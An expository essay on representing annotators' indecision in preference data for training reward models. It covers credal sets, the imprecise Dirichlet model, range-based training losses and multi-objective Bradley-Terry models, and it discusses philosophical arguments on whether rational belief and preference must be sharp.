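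The table shows the conversion for the ten annotators. FGD-Align uses its grades as probabilities in training, so it is fair to treat grades as probabilities here too.

| How the answers become fuzzy numbers | Average | Range for A |
|---|---|---|
| FGD-Align's label table | (0.48, 0.58, 0.68) | 0.53 to 0.63 |
| The same, with undecided as (0, 0.5, 1) | (0.32, 0.58, 0.84) | 0.45 to 0.71 |
| Wins as exactly 1 or 0, undecided as every value from 0 to 1 equally | Flat from 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

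The label table yields a range that is far too narrow and rules out B being better. Widening the triangle for undecided answers helps, but a triangle still has a peak, which implies that the undecided most likely split evenly. Only the flat version adds no assumption to what the annotators said.

A peak can be useful when there is evidence for it, such as forced choices from some of the undecided annotators. Lyon (2015) argues for a model along these lines in *Vague Credence*. On this view, beliefs are nearly always somewhat vague, and precise and imprecise probabilities represent two aspects of them, so a single model should contain both kinds of probability.

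Walley objects that π(p) measures how possible it is that the true probability equals p, when an undecided annotator may have no true probability in mind. With the flat version, a developer can avoid this problem by dropping the degrees of possibility and keeping only the two ends of the range.

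## Modelling indecision as a set of probabilities or reward functions

The ten annotators' range from 0.4 to 0.8 is the simplest kind of credal set, a term that comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. A credal set is usually convex, meaning that every mixture of two members is also a member, and closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold a single probability distribution, while the committee as a whole represents one person's beliefs.

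For an event E and a credal set P,

lower probability of E = the smallest p(E) among all p in P

upper probability of E = the largest p(E) among all p in P,

and the upper probability of E equals 1 minus the lower probability that E does not happen. If the probability that A is better lies between 0.4 and 0.8, the probability that B is better lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

These bounds describe the set completely when there are two outcomes, but may not when there are three. Suppose one committee member gives 0.6 to "A is better", 0.1 to "B is better" and 0.3 to a tie, and another gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Both give a tie 0.2 more probability than a win for B, and so does every mixture of the two. The bounds alone also allow 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, where a tie and a win for B are equally likely. A developer who records ties should therefore store the distributions, not just the bounds.

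### Unknown votes and unsettled values

Levi distinguished between a person whose exact probability nobody has managed to elicit and a person who has no exact probability even after careful reflection. Both cases call for a range of probabilities. The difference affects what we learn by asking the four undecided annotators "If you had to choose?" If each would reliably pick the same answer, the question will reveal the missing votes. If their answers would change each time, it only measures how they choose while undecided.

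A set can also contain reward functions. The theory behind this drops the completeness axiom, which says that of any two options a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Robert Aumann showed in "Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom" (1962) that one utility function can still respect all the preferences of a person who violates this axiom, but it also ranks pairs that the person does not rank. In "Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom" (2004), Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok instead used a set of utility functions, called a multi-utility representation. The person finds A at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B.

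Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane let beliefs and values vary together in "A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences" (1995). Each element of their set pairs a probability distribution with a utility function. This approach suits an annotator who doesn't know whether B's claim is true and is also unsure how much truth matters compared with kindness.

A set of value weights explains the small-improvement test. Suppose A scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for kindness, B scores 1 and 3, and the annotator wavers between weights on accuracy from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest on kindness. With weight w on accuracy, A's lead over B is 4w − 2, which runs from −0.8 to 0.8, so the annotator cannot rank them. Let A+ be A with 0.2 more kindness. A+ beats A under every weight, but its lead over B still runs from −0.66 to 0.86. A single score with a threshold cannot produce this pattern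 if B+, a similarly improved B, also beats B but cannot be ranked against A. A would need more than 1.14 extra points of kindness to beat B under every weight, so the size of the improvement needed to end the hesitation shows how far the annotator's weights range.

A range of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.8 describes how a group might vote, while a range of weights from 0.3 to 0.7 describes what one person has not decided. Converting the range of probabilities into reward gaps does not show which values led to the votes.

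### Three ranges from the same ten answers

| What the range allows for | P(A better) | Reward gap | Ten thousand annotators, same proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided votes going either way | 0.40 to 0.80 | −0.41 to 1.39 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| Few votes, with the undecided dropped | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0 to 1.10 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.33 to 0.83 | −0.69 to 1.61 | 0.40 to 0.80 |

The second row uses Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, which *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) describes. An ordinary Bayesian estimate treats prior knowledge as s imaginary votes, of which a share t goes to A. After n real votes, n(A) of them for A, the estimate is (n(A) + s·t) / (n + s). Walley's model uses every possible value of t, so the estimates run from n(A) / (n + s) to (n(A) + s) / (n + s). With s = 2 and four of six votes for A, the range is 4/8 to 6/8. The third row combines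 the two sources and runs from 4/12 to 10/12.

The width of the second range is s / (n + s), which shrinks as votes accumulate. This width measures how much the best estimate depends on the starting assumption. The range is not a confidence interval. For four votes out of six, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.90, much wider than 0.50 to 0.75.

Walley suggested choosing s between 1 and 2. With s = 1, the range for the six decided votes narrows to 0.57 to 0.71. With s = 2, it includes the estimates from several standard exact priors, which lie between 0.63 and 0.67. That is a decent argument for s = 2, but not a conclusive one. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), a study of equipment failures, found that the model with s = 2 learned too fast when an outcome had never occurred. Preference data often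 includes responses with no votes, because three annotators often all choose the same response.

Letting s vary as well makes the range wider when the votes conflict with prior information, which warns the developer of the conflict. Suppose similar pairs suggest a share of 0.7 to 0.8 for A, and s can be anything from 2 to 10. Four votes for A and two for B give a range of 0.68 to 0.75. Six votes for B and none for A give 0.18 to 0.50, which is over four times as wide.

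Mistakes by annotators cause a more serious problem. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) shows that such a model may learn nothing when the data are an imperfect record of what it estimates. If one annotator in twenty misclicks, some votes for B will appear even where everyone prefers A. However many votes arrive, some priors in the set still put almost all their probability on everyone preferring A, and others on everyone preferring B, so the range stays at 0 to 1. The developer can estimate the share of clicks instead of the share of preferences. The developer can also exclude the most extreme priors, but then has to decide which ones are too extreme.

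Outside evidence can narrow the range that undecided votes leave open. On the two kidney questions compared earlier, about 31% and 97% of the undecided people would have followed the majority. Applying those shares to A and B gives a range of 0.52 to 0.79, which rules out B being better. But choices between patients are a poor guide to choices between chatbot answers, so this would be a weak reason to conclude that B isn't better.

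### Training on a range

Julian Lienen and Eyke Hüllermeier proposed a way to train on a set of targets in "From Label Smoothing to Label Relaxation" (2021). A prediction inside the set gets no penalty, and one outside it gets a penalty that depends on its distance from the set. For a range from l to u and a predicted probability p, the penalty is

- 0 if p lies between l and u
- KL(l, p) if p is below l
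- KL(u, p) if p is above u,

where KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for two outcomes. The slope with respect to the reward gap is 0 inside the range, p − l below it and p − u above it. If the range is 0.4 to 0.8, a prediction of 0.6 gets no penalty, and a prediction of 0.95 gets a penalty of 0.14 and moves back towards 0.8. The slope never decreases as the gap grows, so the penalty is convex, which makes it easy to minimise.

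Label relaxation was originally applied to hard labels. *probly* (2026), which presents tools for uncertainty-aware machine learning, uses it in a benchmark with a tolerance of 0.1. With that tolerance, a vote for A means that the probability of preferring A is at least 0.9, and the pair stops widening the reward gap once the gap reaches 2.2. Label smoothing with the same setting uses an exact target of 0.95, so it also shrinks gaps above 2.9.

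Within the range, the prediction depends on other pairs. *Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) explains that minimising the total loss amounts to choosing one exact target within each set so that the whole dataset fits as well as possible. If the reward model learns from other comparisons that A's accuracy is worth a reward gap of 1, it predicts 0.73 for A over B, and the four undecided annotators don't affect this. This is sensible if the annotators lacked a fact that other pairs supply. It is harder to defend if they were torn between accuracy and kindness, because unrelated pairs then determine a trade-off that they chose to leave open.

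The form of the penalty matters greatly. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a pessimistic version, which uses the log-loss at the least favourable target in the set. An optimistic version can use the log-loss at the most favourable target. The table shows where training on this pair alone would move predictions from three starting values.

| Penalty for the range 0.4 to 0.8 | From 0.45 | From 0.60 | From 0.95 |
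|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the range | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Log-loss at the most favourable target | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Log-loss at the least favourable target | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Soft label of 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Log-loss and Kullback-Leibler divergence differ only by a constant when the target is exact, so they train the model identically, but they behave very differently when the target is a range. Training on the most favourable log-loss in the range strengthens whichever preference the model already has, so two models that start at 0.45 and 0.60 end up favouring different answers. Training on the least favourable log-loss turns any range that includes 0.5 into an exact tie, which defeats the purpose of recording a range.

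*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) trains a model with two outputs, one on optimistic targets and the other on pessimistic targets. It builds its sets of probabilities from existing soft labels by keeping the largest probability as a lower bound and leaving the rest open. With two outcomes, A and B, a soft label of 0.6 for A becomes the range from 0.6 to 1, which excludes every probability that favours B. A hard label of 1 gives no range. The method needs no new annotations, but it cannot recover undecided votes that an earlier step has converted or discarded.

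Range targets also do little when each pair has only one annotator. If that person is undecided, the vote could go either way, so the range is 0 to 1. Every prediction then has a penalty of zero, which has the same effect as discarding the pair. All these losses come from classification, and there appear to be no published tests of them on preference data.

### Ranges from several models or annotators

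A developer can also get a range by training several models. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) keeps models that fit the training data nearly as well as the best one and treats their predictions as a credal set. Several groups have trained ensembles of reward models on preference data, mainly to avoid responses the models disagree on. But an ensemble does not automatically record annotators' indecision. If every model learns from the same half votes, they will all predict 0.6 for A and B given enough data.

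To preserve the range, each model must assign undecided votes by a different rule. One model could give them all to the more accurate response, and another could give them all to the kinder one. On A and B, the first model would learn a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.4. The models would also value accuracy differently on other pairs, so the range of probabilities would become a set of reward functions. Giving all undecided votes to whichever response is listed first wouldn't work, because the order is usually random and the effects would cancel out across the dataset.

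In *Structured Credal Learning*, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) build the set from the annotators. Each annotator counts as one labelling rule, and the set contains all mixtures of these rules. If each annotator always gives the same label to the same example, the width of the set equals the highest disagreement rate between any two annotators. A developer can therefore measure the width instead of choosing it. With ten annotators, about 375 examples labelled by all of them are enough to estimate the width to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

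This width measures disagreement rather than indecision, so one confident vote for A and one for B give a range of 0 to 1 on that pair. Mistakes also widen the set. If two annotators share a view but each makes random errors on 10% of examples, they disagree 18% of the time. Venkatesh and colleagues tested the theory on simulated annotators and did not use preference data.

Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, use held-out examples to decide how wide a range should be:

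1. For each held-out example, they measure the distance between the model's prediction and the annotators' shares.
2. They find a distance that about 90% of the examples do not exceed.
3. For a new example, they include every distribution within that distance of the prediction.

If the distance is 0.15 and the model predicts 0.6, the range is 0.45 to 0.75. When new examples come from the same source as the held-out ones, such ranges contain the annotators' shares at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor. That rate is an average over all examples, so the ranges could miss the annotators' shares much more often on the hard pairs where annotators hesitate.

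Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on images and on ChaosNLI, where annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. ChaosNLI has 100 annotations per example, but preference datasets usually have only a few. If the population is evenly divided, the share of four annotators who prefer a given response has a standard deviation of 0.25, so much of the set's width would be sampling noise.

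A related construction cannot represent the range from 0.4 to 0.8. In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) score a distribution by averaging the scores of the individual labels, weighted by their probabilities, and include it if the result is high enough. They prove that this always gives a credal set. But with two labels, the score is linear in A's probability, so any non-empty range must include 0 or 1. Possibility measures have the same limitation.

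### Four answers and several criteria

None of these ranges comes from an annotator saying that two responses are incomparable. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) adds that answer to "first better", "second better" and "equally good". Its model covers only incomparability caused by conflicting criteria, so a developer who uses it should first remove cases where the annotator lacked a fact or misunderstood the question.

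Each response has d rewards, one per criterion, instead of a single reward. The vector δ lists A's reward minus B's on each criterion. Drago and colleagues require "A better" to be the most likely answer when A is far ahead on every criterion, and "B better" when A is far behind on every criterion. "Equally good" must be the most likely answer when all the differences are zero, and "incomparable" when each response is far ahead on some criterion.

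They prove that, with two or more criteria, no model that meets these requirements can have a convex loss for every answer. The reason is easiest to see when people call extreme conflicts incomparable more than half the time. The leads (x, −x) and (−x, x) are both extreme conflicts when x is large, and their midpoint is (0, 0), a perfect tie. A convex loss at the midpoint cannot exceed the average of the losses at the two ends, so "incomparable" would also have a probability above one half at the tie, and "equally good" could not be the most likely answer there.

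Without convexity, training may stop at a suboptimal solution. This matters less for a reward model built on a language model, because even Bradley-Terry training is not convex in a neural network's parameters.

Their proposed model, the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a score and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that score:

- A better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- B better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
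- Equally good: α
- Incomparable: γ·√d·std(δ) + β,

where std is the standard deviation of the leads, which is large when the criteria pull in different directions. The parameters α and β control how readily the annotator answers "equally good" and "incomparable", and γ controls sensitivity to conflict. With one criterion and no "incomparable" answer, the formula reduces to Davidson's tie model with ν = e^α.

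For two criteria, the incomparability score is γ·|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β. The table uses α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1.

| A's leads | A better | B better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| (2, 2) | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| (2, −2) | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| (4, 0.5) | 41% | 0% | 7% | 51% |

In the last row, "incomparable" is the most likely answer even though A is better on both criteria. This happens because the formula measures how far apart the leads are, whether or not they favour the same option. Drago and colleagues show that keeping γ below 0.71 prevents this for two criteria. With γ = 0.7, A wins 56% of the time in the last row, but the probability of "incomparable" in the row above falls from 82% to 66%. For four or more criteria, no value of γ meets both this condition and the sufficient condition they give for their basic requirements.

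The model fits the invented example, in which 90 people out of 100 preferred A+ to A but 80 were undecided between A+ and B, better than a tie model does. With α close to 0, β = −3 and a strong enough conflict, it can give 90% for A+ over A and 83% undecided between A+ and B, whereas the best Rao-Kupper fit gave 64% and 66%. The model still predicts that almost nobody prefers B to A+, although ten people did, because an improvement that is obvious in the comparison with A must also strongly favour A+ over B.

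### What the four answers can reveal

Drago and colleagues prove several guarantees, assuming that each reward is a weighted sum of known features. If training finds the best fit to N comparisons, the bound on the error in the predicted answers shrinks like 1/√N. If training stops at a local optimum instead, the bound has a second term that is proportional to how often people answer "incomparable", and more data does not remove it. They describe a procedure that finds the best fit for two criteria, but finding an efficient procedure for three remains an open problem.

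A model can predict the answers correctly without recovering all the rewards behind them. Comparisons can identify the sum of the criteria, but they identify the size of a conflict only relative to γ. For example, leads of (2, −2) with γ = 1 and leads of (4, −4) with γ = 0.5 give identical predictions. The data also do not determine which of two learned criteria is accuracy and which is kindness. The ambiguity is much worse with three criteria, because infinitely many rotations of the rewards leave every prediction unchanged. For example, the leads (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, −1.73, 0) have the same sum and standard deviation, so they give the same predictions.

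The learned rewards can still be useful. A policy that is best for the equally weighted sum of the learned criteria is also best for the equally weighted sum of the true criteria. With two criteria, if a policy is optimal for some positive weighting of the learned rewards, no other policy does better on one true criterion without doing worse on the other. With three, this guarantee is only approximate for weights far from equal, and with more than three, the results establish little about unequal weightings. The only experiment is an illustration in a simple grid world, so the model has not yet been tested with human annotators or language-model responses.

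The developer must also choose the number of criteria in advance. Drago and colleagues suggest comparing different numbers on held-out data. They note that finding the fewest criteria that can explain a set of preferences is computationally intractable in general. If the developer allows for only accuracy and kindness but annotators also care about length, the model must attribute conflicts about length to the other two criteria.

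### Exact learning about incomplete preferences

A system can fit several reward functions without using a set of probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues make this point in reply to critics who say that an AI system with little evidence should learn with sets of probabilities. They distinguish between how a system learns and what it learns about. A system can use ordinary Bayesian learning, with one exact prior, to learn that a person's preferences are incomplete. For example, it might conclude that there is an 80% probability that an annotator finds A and B incomparable.

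Benavoli and colleagues model a person's choices with two utility functions and use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, as the prior. Under a Gaussian process, a function's values at any finite list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and a chosen formula determines how smoothly the function varies. If a person picks only A over B, A must have higher utility under both functions. If the person keeps both options, each must have higher utility under one of the functions. Applying Bayes' rule then eliminates pairs of functions that conflict with the recorded choices.

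In their example, the options are numbers from 1 to 9, and each has two hidden utilities. Option 6.8 has utilities of 9.47 and 3.05, both higher than option 2.8's 7.25 and 1.79, so the simulated person picks 6.8. Option 5.2 has utilities of 9.10 and 8.88, so it is worse than 6.8 on the first but better on the second, and the person keeps both 5.2 and 6.8. From 100 choices among 60 options, the method recovered both utility functions up to order-preserving changes of scale. This is a much easier problem than learning from text, because each option is one number and the choices contain no mistakes.

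In a version with noise, the annotator can misjudge each lead. If the error in each lead has a standard deviation of 1, the annotator is undecided 96% of the time when the leads are (2, −2) and picks A 95% of the time when they are (2, 2). The multi-objective Bradley-Terry model gave 82% and 73%, though the two sets of parameters are not directly comparable. More importantly, a large lead on one criterion cannot compensate for a deficit on another in this model, whereas Drago and colleagues' scores for a clear preference depend on the total.

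Benavoli and colleagues are right that these are separate questions, and their example shows that exact learning can handle incomplete preferences. But the example does not fully answer the critics. With only three votes on a pair, the 80% depends heavily on the prior, so someone with no good reason to choose one prior over another has no good reason to settle on 80%. The imprecise Dirichlet model addresses this problem, but it assumes nothing about whether the voters' own preferences are complete. In principle, a developer could combine the two approaches by keeping a set of priors over sets of reward functions, but this would require even more computation and more boundaries to choose.

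*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) presents nine preference models that share the same kind of prior and differ in how they connect utilities to answers. The tutorial does not cover RLHF, but its formulas also work with other machine-learning models. Exact Gaussian-process calculations are too slow for large preference datasets, so the natural adaptation is a language model whose final layer outputs two rewards instead of one.

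### More labels and uncertain boundaries

Learning sets takes more annotation than learning point preferences. A developer needs about ten comparisons, each with a suitably edited response, to locate both ends of an annotator's range of weights to within 0.05 by repeated halving, assuming the annotator never makes a mistake. Drago and colleagues' condition for identifying several rewards from k features requires at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct feature differences, whereas a Bradley-Terry model needs about k. For a language model with 4,096 features, that is about 8.4 million instead of 4,096. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so fewer comparisons could be enough in practice.

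The boundaries of a set can also be as arbitrary as the point it replaces. Counting votes gives a clear reason to set the bounds at 0.4 and 0.8, but there is rarely a comparable reason to bound an annotator's weight on accuracy at exactly 0.3. Walley answers that most such sets describe a person's attitudes only partially, so the bounds can be cautious. If the developer later learns that the annotator would never put less than 0.4 on accuracy, the set can shrink without contradicting anything recorded earlier. But a developer who wants to be safe will choose wide bounds, which often leave A and B unranked even when the annotator could have ranked them.

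## Whether coherence requires a single number

Some philosophers think that leaving A and B unranked, or giving their comparison a range of probabilities, is a mistake in itself. They argue that people with inexact probabilities or incomplete preferences can end up worse off by their own standards. If they are right, a developer has a reason to represent an annotator's indecision as an exact number, whatever the annotator meant by it.

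### One price for buying and selling

Suppose the next annotator must choose answer A or answer B. One ticket pays $1 if they pick A and another pays $1 if they pick B, so exactly one ticket will pay. In the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, a person's probability for an event is the one price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.

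If someone prices the A ticket at $0.70 and the B ticket at $0.50, a bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.20. They get $1 back whatever the annotator picks, so they lose $0.20. If their prices are $0.50 and $0.30, the bookmaker can buy both tickets from them for $0.80, and they lose $0.20 again because they have to pay out $1. Only prices that add up to $1 avoid a certain loss, so the prices have to behave like probabilities.

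The loss on low prices occurs only because the person must sell at the same price at which they would buy. Walley drops this assumption. In his theory, the lower probability is the most a person will pay for a ticket, and the upper probability is the least they will accept for it. The ten annotators' answers put the probability of A between 0.4 and 0.8, which gives these prices:

| Ticket | Buys for at most | Sells for at least |
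|---|---|---|
| A | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| B | $0.20 | $0.60 |

A bookmaker who sells both tickets to this person receives at most $0.60 and pays out $1. A bookmaker who buys both from them pays at least $1.40 and collects $1. The person will neither buy nor sell the A ticket at $0.60.

More complicated combinations of trades can't guarantee a loss either:

1. Take any probability in the range, such as 0.6. At that probability, the A ticket has an expected value of $0.60 and the B ticket $0.40.
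2. The person never pays more than these amounts for a ticket and never sells one for less. Each trade therefore has an expected gain of zero or more, and so does any combination of trades.
3. Trades that lost money whichever answer the annotator picked would have a negative expected gain. The person therefore never accepts such a combination.

The proof works for any credal set because it uses only one member of the set. Avoiding a sure loss requires at least one probability that fits the person's prices, and there can be more than one.

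Jon Williamson objects that separate prices reveal little about what someone believes, since a timid person may refuse every bet except at very favourable odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters this objection with Mark Kaplan's point that people who name 0.8 because someone demanded a number may have no reason to choose 0.8. Williamson is right that refusals alone can't distinguish a wide range of probabilities from timidity, but a number that someone gives under pressure is no easier to interpret.

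### Two bets and a sure gain

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a person with a range of probabilities can pass up a sure gain. Suppose someone's probability for a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. They care only about money, and they know they will be offered a bet against H and, immediately afterwards, a bet on H.

| Choice | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain at 0.1 | Expected gain at 0.8 |
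|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet against H | −$10 | +$15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet on H | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

For someone with an exact probability p, the bet against H is worth taking if p is below 0.6, and the bet on H if p is above 0.4. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so they always take at least one bet. For someone with the range, each bet has a negative expected gain at one end, so refusing each of them seems permissible. But if they refuse both, they get nothing, when taking both would have given them $5 for certain.

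The ten annotators' range has the same problem at different stakes. Suppose a bet that the next annotator picks A wins $9 or loses $11, and a bet that the annotator doesn't pick A wins $13 or loses $7. The expected gain from each bet runs from −$3 to $5 across the range, but taking both bets guarantees a gain of $2.

Isaac Levi accepted that refusing both bets can be rational. Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, notes that the usual rule against choosing dominated options doesn't forbid refusing both, because the person never chooses between both bets and neither in a single decision. But the person knew from the start that both bets were coming, which makes the refusal hard to defend.

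Another reply is to assess the whole sequence, so that anyone who refuses the bet against H must take the bet on H. Elga objects that this makes a choice depend on irrelevant history. Someone offered only the bet on H may refuse it, but someone who has already refused the bet against H must accept it, even though the payoffs are the same and money is all they care about. Elga also considers letting the refusal narrow the person's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, but then their opinion about H changes without any new evidence, as if putting on a rain poncho should make a person more confident that it will rain.

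A stricter choice rule also avoids the problem. Acting on the middle of the range, 0.45, would work here, but it would mean valuing a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. Elga reasonably asks why an exact price is acceptable if an exact probability is not. A better rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected gain is highest. Elga first thought this rule could also lead someone to refuse both bets, but conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that it does not.

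*Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani, 2016) shows why with a calculation. If the person takes the bet against H, also taking the bet on H guarantees them $5, whereas refusing it has a lowest expected gain of −$5. If they refuse the bet against H, taking the bet on H has a lowest expected gain of −$7.50, so they would refuse that too. Because they can foresee this, their first choice is between $5 and nothing, and they take both bets.

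This reply requires people to predict their own next choice. Chandler's proof that the rule always leads people to accept at least one bet assumes they are certain that they will choose rationally, keep the same beliefs and remember what they did. Chandler also proves that several more permissive rules allow refusing both bets even under these assumptions. Mahtani argues that people with imprecise probabilities bet unstably, which would make such predictions unreliable. This objection is serious for people but less so for software, because a developer can store the bounds and fix the rule in advance.

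### Trading A+ for B and B for A

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele point out that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that no two goods are ever incomparable. Philosophers do make such an argument, using trades instead of bets. Let A+ again be answer A with one warmer sentence. Suppose an assistant prefers A+ to A but cannot rank B against either. It drafts A+, then replaces it with B because it does not prefer A+ to B. It then replaces B with A because it does not prefer B to A. It ends up with A, although it could have kept A+.

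Such a series of trades is called a money pump, because someone could charge the assistant for making them. This version comes from Ruth Chang. Gustafsson examines it in detail in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) and calls it non-forcing, because the assistant's preferences permit both trades without requiring them. The assistant could stop at B, which it doesn't consider worse than A+.

A developer can end up worse off in the same way without anyone exploiting them. Suppose they replace their chatbot whenever annotators do not prefer the current version to the new one. They replace a chatbot that answers like A+ with one that answers like B, then replace that with one that answers like A. Annotators were undecided about both changes, but all of them would prefer the first version to the third.

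The team can prevent this by comparing each new version with every version it has retired. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) proposes a general policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, the assistant can replace A+ with B but must then keep B.

Thornley shows that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades. Suppose the agent has given up A+, and the policy now rules out X for being worse than A+, leaving only Y, which is worse than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A+. Every option available after giving up A+ would then be worse than A+, so an agent with foresight would have kept A+.

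Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind because they treat a sunk cost as a reason. Once A+ is gone, only the remaining options should matter. On this view, the mistake is giving up A+. Someone who ends up with A has reason to regret turning down A+, but not B, which they do not prefer to A. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person actually does later, so giving up A+ is irrational even if they stop at B.

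Strangely, the person must then refuse B, even though they do not think it is worse than A+, because someone might later offer them A. Gustafsson still finds the overall case for completeness compelling. That case also relies on the principle that preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation, however unlikely, in which they would cause this kind of trouble.

Whether an ideally rational person would ignore past options matters less to a developer. An assistant that remembers what it turned down avoids a loss that everyone would recognise, which is a good reason to build one. But an assistant that forgets its earlier drafts cannot follow this policy. The policy also makes the assistant's choices look more complete over time, because after giving up A+ it always keeps B rather than switching to A, as if it preferred B.

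Thornley disputes a broader claim, common in writing on AI safety, that theorems prove an agent will make self-defeating choices unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences have an expected-utility representation exactly when they satisfy four axioms, including completeness. It does not show that violating an axiom leads to losses. Dutch book arguments constrain probabilities, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated choices, but it assumes complete preferences.

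Thornley is right about these theorems. Money-pump arguments have disputable premises, which Gustafsson defends at length in his book. But the chatbot team found that incomplete preferences can still cause harm.

### Learning that widens a range

Other objections concern what happens to a range when new evidence arrives. "Dilation for Sets of Probabilities" (1993), by Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman, studies cases where learning something makes a range wider. Suppose an annotation tool tosses a fair coin to decide which answer appears on the left, and the developer loses the record of the order. The probability that A was on the left is exactly 0.5. The developer can still see from the log that the annotator clicked the answer on the left.

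Let p be the probability that the annotator picks A, which lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The probability that A was on the left and the annotator clicked left is 0.5p. The probability of a left click is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Therefore

P(A on the left, given a left click) = 0.5p / 0.5 = p.

The click on the left has changed the probability from exactly 0.5 to p, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. A click on the right would have changed it to 1 − p, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, either click would give a range from 0 to 1. Roger White objects that people who know they will have the same vague opinion whatever they learn should already have it.

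The usual reply is that the click is relevant. A left click would suggest that A was on the left if the developer knew that the annotator liked A, and that B was on the left if the developer knew that the annotator liked B. The range widens because the developer doesn't know which one the annotator likes. The two ranges from 0 to 1 also represent different opinions, because every probability in the credal set that rises after a left click falls after a right click. This answers White's objection fairly well.

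But dilation can still lead someone to pay to avoid free information. Suppose a bet wins $12 if A was on the left and loses $10 if it was not. Before anyone checks the click, its expected gain is $1. After a left click, its lowest expected gain is 0.4 × 12 − 0.6 × 10 = −$1.20, and after a right click it is −$5.60. Someone who chooses by the lowest expected gain would take the bet now but refuse it after either click, so they would pay up to $1 not to see the log. Elga mentions this drawback of the rule that handles the two bets so well in his errata. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility with exact probabilities would never pay to avoid free information.

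A range of probabilities can also fail to narrow as evidence arrives, which philosophers call inertia. Suppose one of the two answers is better, and an expert is four times as likely to favour A if A is better than if B is. If the expert favours A, a starting probability q that A is better becomes 4q / (4q + 1 − q). A probability of 0 stays at 0, a probability of 1 stays at 1, and the values in between still fill the whole interval, so a range from 0 to 1 stays the same however many independent experts agree.

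| Starting range | After one verdict for A | After three verdicts for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.04 to 0.997 | 0.39 to 0.9998 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.31 to 0.97 | 0.88 to 0.998 |

Walley accepts this result, since the widest possible range is a trivial model and nobody should expect to learn much from it. He recommends slightly narrower ranges. Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that a range from 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. The imprecise Dirichlet model starts with that range for the next vote but avoids the problem, because votes can correct each of its priors and so narrow the range. Excluding the extremes solves the problem in practice, but the exact cut-off matters greatly when there is little evidence, as the table shows.

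### Whose coherence is at stake

Nobody offers annotators trades or bets on the responses they compare, so their indecision never leads to a sure loss. It may also be entirely reasonable. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that people can always violate completeness without making decisions that leave them worse off, and that their judgements about their own welfare can be incomplete. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, argue that the pattern found in the small-improvement test need not make rational choice impossible.

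The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes Richard Jeffrey's middle position. He didn't think rationality always requires definite preferences, but he was willing to use a uniform distribution as an exact description of his own uncertainty. Counting an undecided annotator as half a vote for each answer is similar. Kaplan would call this unjustified precision, and the kidney study gives a practical reason to agree, since its undecided votes did not split evenly.

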